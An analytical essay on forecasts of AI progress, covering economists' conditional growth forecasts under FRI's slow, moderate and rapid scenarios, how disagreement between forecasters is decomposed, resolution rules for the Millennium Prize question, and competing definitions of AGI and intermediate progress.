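In the economic effects study, everybody had the same three descriptions. These are the economists' median forecasts for 2030:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Annual growth in labour productivity | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| Unemployment | 5.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% |
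| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 8.0% | 12.9% | 24.2% | 10.1% |
| AI's share of US electricity use | 2.3% | 4.9% | 7.4% | 4.0% |
| Median household income | $83,046 | $85,000 | $87,000 | $83,967 |

After five years, growth of 2.6% a year would leave the economy about 3% larger than growth of 2.0%. That is a lot of money, but a small gain for a world in which AI can do almost any five-day programming job. The economists' main explanation was that businesses adopt new technology slowly, as they did with electricity and personal computers. Even in the moderate scenario, the economists expected generative AI to assist with only about an eighth of work hours.

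The growth forecasts cover the five years up to the *beginning* of 2030, but the scenarios describe AI at the *end* of 2030. If the moderate scenario's capabilities arrived in the summer of 2030, they could not affect the growth figure. This mismatch is one reason to expect a small difference in forecast growth between scenarios, even if AI eventually has a large effect.

These conditional forecasts are easier to compare across surveys than the scenario probabilities. In LEAP's February survey, the median economist expected growth of 2.3% in the slow scenario, 2.8% in the moderate and 3.0% in the rapid. All three are within 0.3 percentage points of the figures above, although LEAP's economists thought the rapid scenario twice as likely. Other professions expected faster growth. The median computer scientist in LEAP, for example, expected 3.5% in the moderate scenario and 5.0% in the rapid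 one.

### Two forecasters who disagree

With a probability and a growth rate for each scenario, it is possible to work out why two people's overall forecasts differ. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with two invented forecasters:

| | Probability of rapid | Growth if rapid | Growth otherwise | Overall growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 8.0% | 2.0% | 4.4% |
| B | 10% | 6.0% | 2.4% | 2.76% |

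A's overall figure is 0.4 × 8.0 + 0.6 × 2.0 = 4.4, and B's is 0.1 × 6.0 + 0.9 × 2.4 = 2.76. The gap is 1.64 percentage points.

To see how much of the gap comes from the pace of AI, suppose that A adopts B's probability but keeps the same growth rates. A's forecast falls to 2.6%, a drop of 1.8 points. If A first adopts B's growth rates, the forecast falls by 0.56 points, and then adopting B's probability lowers it by only another 1.08. Because the result depends on the order, a reasonable solution is to average the two:

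| | Probability changes first | Growth rates change first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of AI | 1.80 | 1.08 | 1.44 |
| Effect of AI | −0.16 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| Total gap | 1.64 | 1.64 | 1.64 |

The pace of AI accounts for 88% of the gap, but A and B also disagree about its effects. A expects two points more growth than B in the rapid scenario and 0.4 points less otherwise. These differences nearly cancel out because the rapid scenario is less likely.

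### Do economists disagree about AI or about the economy?

Real economists showed the opposite pattern to A and B. Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' forecasts and split their variance, the average squared distance from the mean, into parts. For growth up to 2030, individuals' own uncertainty accounted for about 84% of the variance. Disagreement about growth within a scenario accounted for 16.1%, and disagreement about how likely the rapid scenario was accounted for only 0.3%.

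These last two correspond to standard deviations of about 0.6 and 0.08 percentage points of growth. The shares were 19.4% and 0.3% for growth up to 2050, and 39.7% and 0.2% for the labour force participation rate in 2050.

Cunningham had concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". Karger and colleagues conclude the reverse. Their calculation is sound, but it doesn't quite support that conclusion.

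The 0.3% is small partly because economists on average expect the rapid scenario to make little difference to growth. The part of the variance that comes from pace is

Var(*p*) × *D*²

where *p* is each economist's probability of the rapid scenario and *D* is the difference between average growth in that scenario and average growth otherwise. For A and B, *D* is about 5.4 points. The published results imply that for the real economists it is only about 1 point, and that their probabilities have a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. If they had expected the rapid scenario to add 5.4 points to growth, the same disagreement about its probability would have moved their forecasts by about 0.45 points instead of 0.08. The low figure therefore doesn't mean that economists agree about the pace of AI.

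The 16.1% includes disagreements unrelated to AI. Two economists might agree about AI, both giving the rapid scenario a 10% chance and expecting it to add two points to growth. But if one expects a recession and forecasts 1.5% growth without rapid progress, while the other forecasts 2.5%, the calculation counts the whole difference as disagreement within scenarios. Several respondents mentioned recessions, trade wars and falling immigration. A better measure would be the difference between each person's forecasts for the rapid and slow scenarios, which removes most of the effect of their views on the rest of the economy.

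The calculation also merges the slow and moderate scenarios, because Karger and colleagues asked for a full range of outcomes only for the rapid scenario and overall. About two-thirds of the 16.1% comes from this merged category, so that share can't be disagreement about the AI in the rapid scenario.

Merging can also turn a disagreement about pace into one about effects. Suppose that two economists both expect growth of 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3% in the three scenarios:

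| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Growth if not rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First economist | 80% | 10% | 10% | 2.07% |
| Second economist | 10% | 80% | 10% | 2.53% |

They disagree only about the pace of AI, but both give the rapid scenario 10%, so the calculation shows no disagreement about pace and almost half a point of disagreement about effects. In practice this problem is probably small. The median forecasts for the slow and moderate scenarios are only 0.6 points apart, and a rough estimate from the spread of the economists' probabilities suggests that the problem accounts for about a tenth of the 16.1%.

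It is harder to tell how much comes from people reading the scenarios differently. One economist might picture the moderate scenario with its household and factory robots, while another might ignore the robots and think only of software. If both gave it 50%, they would appear to agree about the pace of AI while imagining different technologies. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this problem but think it is small, because forecasters who departed from the text usually did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. This gives some reassurance about comparing forecasters with each other, but less about using their forecasts, since growth "in the rapid scenario" may be growth in a world with fewer robots than the scenario describes.

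The 2050 forecasts have a more serious problem because the scenarios specify what AI can do in 2030 but not how it develops over the next twenty years. One economist wrote that by 2050 AI would probably reach the rapid scenario's level in all three scenarios. Another gave high growth forecasts for all three because they saw a substantial chance that AI would take off between 2030 and 2050. Someone who expected AI to stall after 2030 would give much lower forecasts. The calculation would count this difference as disagreement about economics, although it is actually disagreement about the pace of AI, as Cunningham said it would be.

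The survey results show that economists' growth forecasts for 2030 differ mostly for reasons other than the probability they give the rapid scenario. This doesn't rule out Cunningham's view of the published forecasts, which assume that AI will automate anywhere from a few percent of tasks to all of them. Karger and colleagues note that their sample may not include people with the most extreme expectations. Cunningham could be right about the dispute between Acemoglu and those who expect explosive growth, even if most economists in the survey disagree about something else.

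### Risks in the slow and rapid scenarios

In May and June 2026, LEAP's panelists gave conditional forecasts of several harms from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's report on these forecasts describes the slow and rapid scenarios only briefly, but both descriptions match the openings of the 2025 texts, so the scenarios are almost certainly the same.

| Median expert forecast | Slow | Rapid |
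|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| AI's share of all catastrophic risk | About 30% | 67% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

A catastrophe here is an event that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. FRI summarises the difference between the scenarios as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100. For 2030 the difference is more than twelvefold, but people are bad at estimating probabilities as small as 0.08%.

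The differences do not isolate the effect of better AI, because some panelists may have imagined that a world with rapid progress would also have more international rivalry or weaker regulation, which could be dangerous in themselves. In their written answers, both optimists and pessimists said that faster progress would give governments and society less time to adapt.

FRI's report doesn't give catastrophe forecasts for the moderate scenario, although the panel thought it the most likely of the three. There is no obvious way to estimate the missing figure, because the midpoint between 2% and 10% is 6% if one averages the percentages but about 4.5% if one assumes that each step between scenarios multiplies the risk by the same amount.

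This makes a large difference to estimates of the overall risk. With LEAP's February medians for the scenarios scaled to add up to 100%, the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 would be about 4% if the moderate scenario were as safe as the slow one, and about 8% if it were as dangerous as the rapid one.

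## Other ways to define intermediate progress

FRI describes the moderate scenario with about ten claims and has a panel judge the outcome. Other organisations have defined milestones in AI progress by a single event, a share of human work, a story for planners or the inputs to an economic model. Each approach avoids some of the scenario's problems but creates new ones, and readers can rarely use a forecast based on one definition to answer a question about another.

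### The Millennium Prize question

In LEAP's second survey, FRI asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. The median expert gave a 60% chance by the end of 2040. Murphy and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts gave more than 81% and another quarter gave less than 30%.

AI has since solved two of the problems, Navier–Stokes in September 2026 and the Riemann hypothesis in November. Few people expected this so soon. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026), a member of LEAP, admits to having forecast only a 7% chance of this by December 2027. Todd also cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving such a problem was about 2054.

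Under FRI's own criteria, however, the question is still open. FRI needs a credible report from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which chose the problems, that AI has found a solution or that people have found one with substantial help from AI. Without such a report, the answer is "No". The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) set out a slow procedure for awarding a prize:

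1. A refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute publishes the solution.
2. Mathematicians examine it for at least two years and generally accept it.
3. The institute asks a committee of at least three people to study it, then makes the final decision.

FRI's criteria don't mention the prize or the two years, so it is unclear whether the institute has to finish this procedure first. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also worked on the LEAP report, assumed it does. In FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he explains that a solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025 to count by the end of 2027. He therefore gave 2% for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave about 20% for 2030, and Mayland suspects the institute's fine print lowered their forecasts.

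If Mayland is right about the procedure, the 2026 proofs came too late for the 2027 deadline. For one of them to meet the 2030 deadline, a journal would have to publish it by the end of 2028. The institute recognised the only earlier solution, a proof of the Poincaré conjecture, about seven years after publication. With the same delay, a proof published in 2027 would count in 2034, so the answer would be "No" for 2030 and "Yes" for 2040.

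A more lenient judge might need only a public statement from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which has come close to making one. Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) says that the problem has "apparently been settled". Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) calls the announcement of a formally verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis "a moment of enormous historic significance", but it also says that reaching the required human understanding will be arduous, and it defends the unhurried evaluation. These statements are probably too cautious to settle FRI's question, though a slightly bolder one next year might be enough.

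Under the strict reading, a forecaster's score depends more on knowing the rules than on foresight about AI. If the 2027 question resolves to "No", Mayland's 2% will get a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0004. Someone who foresaw in 2025 that AI would solve a problem within two years, and so answered 95%, will get a very poor 0.9025.

It could also be hard to decide how much credit AI deserves for a solution. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that about 10,000 OpenAI agents found the Navier–Stokes proof but relied heavily on a strategy developed by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. FRI would presumably accept this as a solution found by AI. For the Riemann hypothesis, which a mathematician proved with Claude, FRI's panel of five specialists would first have to decide how much the AI had contributed.

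OpenAI will not claim the prize, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. This shouldn't matter much, because the institute doesn't accept direct submissions and follows the literature itself. But someone still has to get the proof into a journal, which should be easier for Navier–Stokes because OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) came with both a written paper and a computer-checked version.

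Slightly different wording would avoid most of these delays. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires an AI "operating independently" and publication in a peer-reviewed journal, but no waiting period or approval from the institute. The Navier–Stokes proof could meet these criteria on the day it is published, if the agents worked independently enough. The median forecast from 17 forecasters was December 2035.

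A single event is simpler to use as a criterion because nobody has to weigh AI's progress in mathematics against its progress in housework, but an event in one field is a poor guide to AI's general level. When FRI wrote the question, solving a Millennium Prize Problem seemed to require much more advanced AI than the moderate scenario describes. AI has now solved one, but it still writes research papers that experts reject. The best-seller milestone has a similar weakness, since a novel's sales depend on much more than the AI that wrote it.

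### Ninety per cent of the tasks

A definition based on human work can cover many more abilities. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panelists when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist. It defined AGI as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
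- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

For office work, matching a 90th-percentile professional on 90% of tasks is much harder than meeting the moderate scenario, which usually requires only ordinary professional reliability. The same kind of definition could describe intermediate progress if the thresholds were lowered, for example to the median professional and half of the tasks.

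The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050. The condition is easy to overlook, but it changes the answer. The overall chance by 2050 is only about

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5/0.8 = 62.5%. The experts' conditional chance reaches 75% in 2065, so it reaches 62.5% in roughly 2057. The calculation is approximate because it combines medians from separate answers. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047.

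The percentages depend on how one divides a job into tasks, so the definition is less measurable than it looks. Suppose a lawyer's 40-hour week consists of nine one-hour tasks and one 31-hour negotiation. An AI that did everything except negotiate would do 90% of the tasks but only 22.5% of the hours. FRI doesn't provide a list of tasks, so each panelist would have to imagine one.

The word "every" also makes the AGI criterion very demanding, because a single difficult occupation is enough to make the answer "No", whereas for the three scenarios FRI asks which is closest overall. But the AGI criterion doesn't involve robots. AGI could therefore arrive without the moderate scenario's household robots, and the moderate scenario could come true decades before AGI.

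This cost limit is clearer than the moderate scenario's. "Equivalent human labor" suggests the cost of paying people to do the same work, however quickly the AI does it. The novel in the earlier example takes a writer 2,000 hours at $30 an hour, which comes to $60,000. The AI could cost up to five times that, or $300,000. The moderate scenario's limit would be either $300 or $60,000, depending on the reading.

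AGI has to be commercially available, while the moderate scenario requires only that a system exists. The internal model that OpenAI used for Navier–Stokes could not count as AGI, however capable it was, until the company sold access to it.

A footnote in FRI's post also gives a different definition, in which AI exceeds "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is much harder than outperforming nine-tenths of professionals. The panelists presumably saw the longer definition, so anyone who quotes the 2050 date should use that one.

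### Scenarios for the British government

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains five stories that British officials can use to test their policies. The office varied six uncertainties: AI's capabilities, access to models, security, adoption, job losses and international cooperation. It developed the method for an earlier set of scenarios, when it took two extremes for each of five uncertainties, giving 32 combinations. The office eliminated the implausible ones, and experts chose five of the remaining 13 by vote.

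The new scenarios follow three paths for AI's capabilities. In the middle one, AI "matches most humans at most cognitive tasks" by 2030 and outperforms them in certain domains. Two of the five stories share this path:

- In "Augmented Growth", people remain involved in most tasks, companies create many new roles and the economy booms.
- In "Transformation Economy", companies remove people from most tasks, many workers lose their jobs and most of the profits go abroad.

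This illustrates why FRI wanted to keep adoption out of its own scenarios. The AI is equally capable in both stories, so someone who knew only its capabilities could not tell which would follow. An official planning a retraining scheme can check whether the scheme would work in both.

The stories are not predictions, and the office doesn't estimate their likelihood. It says they are not mutually exclusive and the real future will include elements of each. A forecaster therefore can't divide 100% among them, and nobody will be able to say in 2031 that one of them was right. This is not a serious defect for planning, because a story can reveal a weakness without a probability attached. For example, a hospital planning for a flood can discover that its emergency generator is in the basement without knowing exactly how likely the flood is.

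The middle path is a very vague measure of progress. Most people can't program at all, so an AI that writes simple programs already matches "most humans" at programming, even though it may be far worse than most programmers. The moderate scenario's comparison with experienced freelancers is much stricter.

The office also describes the three paths by their pace, as progress that has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030. The same outcome can fit one path by pace and another by level. For example, if AI matched most people at most cognitive tasks in 2027 and then barely improved, its level would fit the middle path, but its pace would fit the slow one.

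### Paths through an economic model

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, define progress by the numbers they put into a model of the American economy. The Anthropic Institute, which belongs to the AI company, published the paper in September. Five inputs describe AI:

- the share of tasks it affects
- how widely people use it for those tasks
- how much it raises productivity on each one
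- how much of its use replaces workers instead of helping them
- how many new tasks for people appear for each task it automates

Two more inputs describe labour market frictions, which affect how easily displaced workers find other jobs. The model then calculates growth, wages and unemployment for three paths.

| Path | GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | Effect on workers |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% higher | Unemployment rises by a tenth of a point |
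| Substantial | 8.3% higher | Employment in cognitive occupations falls by 4% |
| Extreme | 32% higher | Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed |

The advantage of this approach is that a disagreement about the result leads back to a disagreement about an input. But the middle path doesn't correspond to any particular level of capability. As a rough approximation, ignoring how capital and wages adjust, the gain in output is

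share of work affected × share of that work done with AI × gain where people use it

If AI can help with 40% of all work, people use it for half of that, and it raises output by 40% where they use it, the total gain is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 8%. If it can help with 80% of work but people use it for only a quarter of that, the gain is the same. AI can help with twice as much work in the second case, but both cases would look "substantial".

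The model also leaves out recessions, financial crises and rapid advances in robotics. The omission of robotics is the main reason that Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030, and it means the model excludes the moderate scenario's robots. In the model, AI speeds up research, but this adds little to growth even on the extreme path, because physical tasks still hold research back. Someone who expects AI research to accelerate itself would reject that result, and the model could not represent their view.

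Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the paths, but they asked 10,980 American adults about the inputs, for example when AI could do each of eight cognitive tasks and how long a displaced worker would take to find a new job. With the median answers as inputs, the model's results were close to the substantial path. The 8% higher GDP is an output of the model, so the survey doesn't show that the median American expects it.

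### What "middle" means in each definition

The Millennium Prize question and LEAP's definition of AGI each set a single threshold, so they have no middle case. The table shows their thresholds beside the middle cases of the other definitions.

| | Capability or adoption | Comparison with people | Cost limit | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate scenario | Capability | Mostly professionals of 2025 | Computing costs no more than a professional's salary | An expert panel, by best match |
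| Millennium Prize question | One achievement | Could people have done it without AI? (only if they shared the work) | None | Clay Mathematics Institute; five mathematicians assess AI's help |
| LEAP's AGI | Capability, in a commercial product | 90th-percentile professionals of 2025 | Five times the cost of human labour | A majority of LEAP panelists |
| UK middle path | Capability; its two stories add adoption | Most humans, at most cognitive tasks | None | Nobody |
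| Substantial path | Both | No fixed standard | AI does a task only where it is cheaper than a worker | Nobody; a model calculates the effects |

Suppose that by the end of 2030 AI can do nearly all desk work as well as an ordinary professional, at about the same cost, but few companies use it and household robots still break plates. FRI's panel would probably choose the moderate scenario, despite the robots' failures. Most LEAP panelists would presumably say that AGI doesn't exist, because the AI is no better than an ordinary professional. The world would be on the British government's middle path but match neither of the stories for that path, since both involve much more adoption. In the Anthropic Institute's model, low adoption could make the effects "modest". The answer to the Millennium Prize question would depend on what a journal and a committee decided.

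Economists in the economic effects study expected annual growth of 3.3% in the rapid scenario and 2.0% in the slow one. That difference would make the economy about 6.5% larger after five years, which is less than the 8.3% gain on the Anthropic Institute's middle path. The baselines differ, because even the slow scenario includes some benefit from AI, but treating "moderate" and "substantial" as synonyms would still be badly misleading.

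### All tasks or all occupations?

Changing one noun in a question can move a forecast by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the exact wording of two questions in AI Impacts' 2023 survey about AI surpassing people at everything. One was when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other was when all occupations would be fully automatable, meaning that people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For both, respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore advantages that come simply from being human, such as being eligible for a jury.

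| | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 1,714 | 774 |
| 10% chance by | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance by | 2047 | 2116 |

The date for occupations was 69 years later than the date for tasks, but it should be no later, because machines that can do every task better than people can do every job that consists of those tasks. The gap also exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so it isn't an accident of one sample.

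Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities. It may be a framing effect, in which people answer the same question differently when it is worded differently. Respondents may not have seen tasks and occupations as so closely connected. Only the question about tasks told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated.

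This last difference seems the best explanation. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a late date for automating every job. The assumption about disruption seems too weak to explain a 69-year gap, unless respondents thought science was very likely to collapse. AI Impacts could test both ideas by giving a random half of respondents the occupation question without the preparatory ones, and by using the same assumption in both versions.

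The survey's estimates also depended on how it asked for dates. Some respondents gave the number of years until a 50% chance of AI surpassing people at every task, and their combined estimate was 17 years. Others gave probabilities for fixed dates, and their combined estimate was 34 years.

The 2116 figure also doesn't show how divided the respondents were. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the answers and found that, for 2080 and 2100, many respondents gave full automation of occupations a probability near zero and many others a probability near 100%. AI Impacts averaged the probabilities for each year and reported when the average reached 50%. An average of 50% could mean that half the respondents said 0% and half said 100%, with nobody saying 50%.

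Adamczewski found that the experts' date for automating tasks has received far more publicity than their date for automating occupations. He proposed combining the two into a single estimate, which gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He also recommends publishing the spread of opinion, which is more informative than any single date. For 2048, the middle half of the experts' probabilities ran from 1% to 60%.

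The moderate scenario mixes task and occupation wording. Emptying a dishwasher is a task, while replacing a customer service team comes close to automating an occupation. LEAP's definition of AGI uses both in one sentence, referring to 90% of the tasks in "every" occupation. The panel's median of 2050 doesn't show that its members had tasks in mind, even though it is close to 2047, because the surveys were more than two years apart and the panel's date applies only if AGI arrives before 2100.

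### What probabilities leave out

O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object to asking experts for probabilities at all. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, they argue that such surveys "mask the uncertainty and diversity" normal in science. They criticise AI Impacts for treating AI researchers as people with special knowledge of the future, and for asking questions that did not let respondents frame the risks in their own way.

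For their own survey, in the summer of 2024, they invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses, a little over 4% of the number invited. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The 3,718 answers fell into about fifty categories. The most common was malicious use, at 11%, followed by misuse at 10%, misinformation at 9% and jobs at 7%. Only 3% named existential risks, such as human extinction.

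This result is compatible with AI Impacts' survey, in which between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. A researcher might give extinction a 10% chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. The open question showed what researchers worried about most, which AI Impacts' probabilities could not, but it didn't measure how likely they thought extinction was.

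The criticism applies more to headlines that reduce a survey to one number than to surveys that publish the full range of answers. LEAP's figures of 30% and 81% for the Millennium Prize question clearly show that the experts disagree. Across LEAP's questions, Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the variation in forecasts to differences between people and the other half to each person's own uncertainty.

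Publishing the range still leaves FRI to choose the questions. If FRI never asks about something, only written answers can show that half the panel considers it important. LEAP's experts wrote more than 460,000 words of explanation in the first three surveys. These explanations can also show whether someone who gives the moderate scenario 50% is imagining its robots or ignoring them. A survey needs percentages too, because explanations can't be scored in 2031 the way percentages can.
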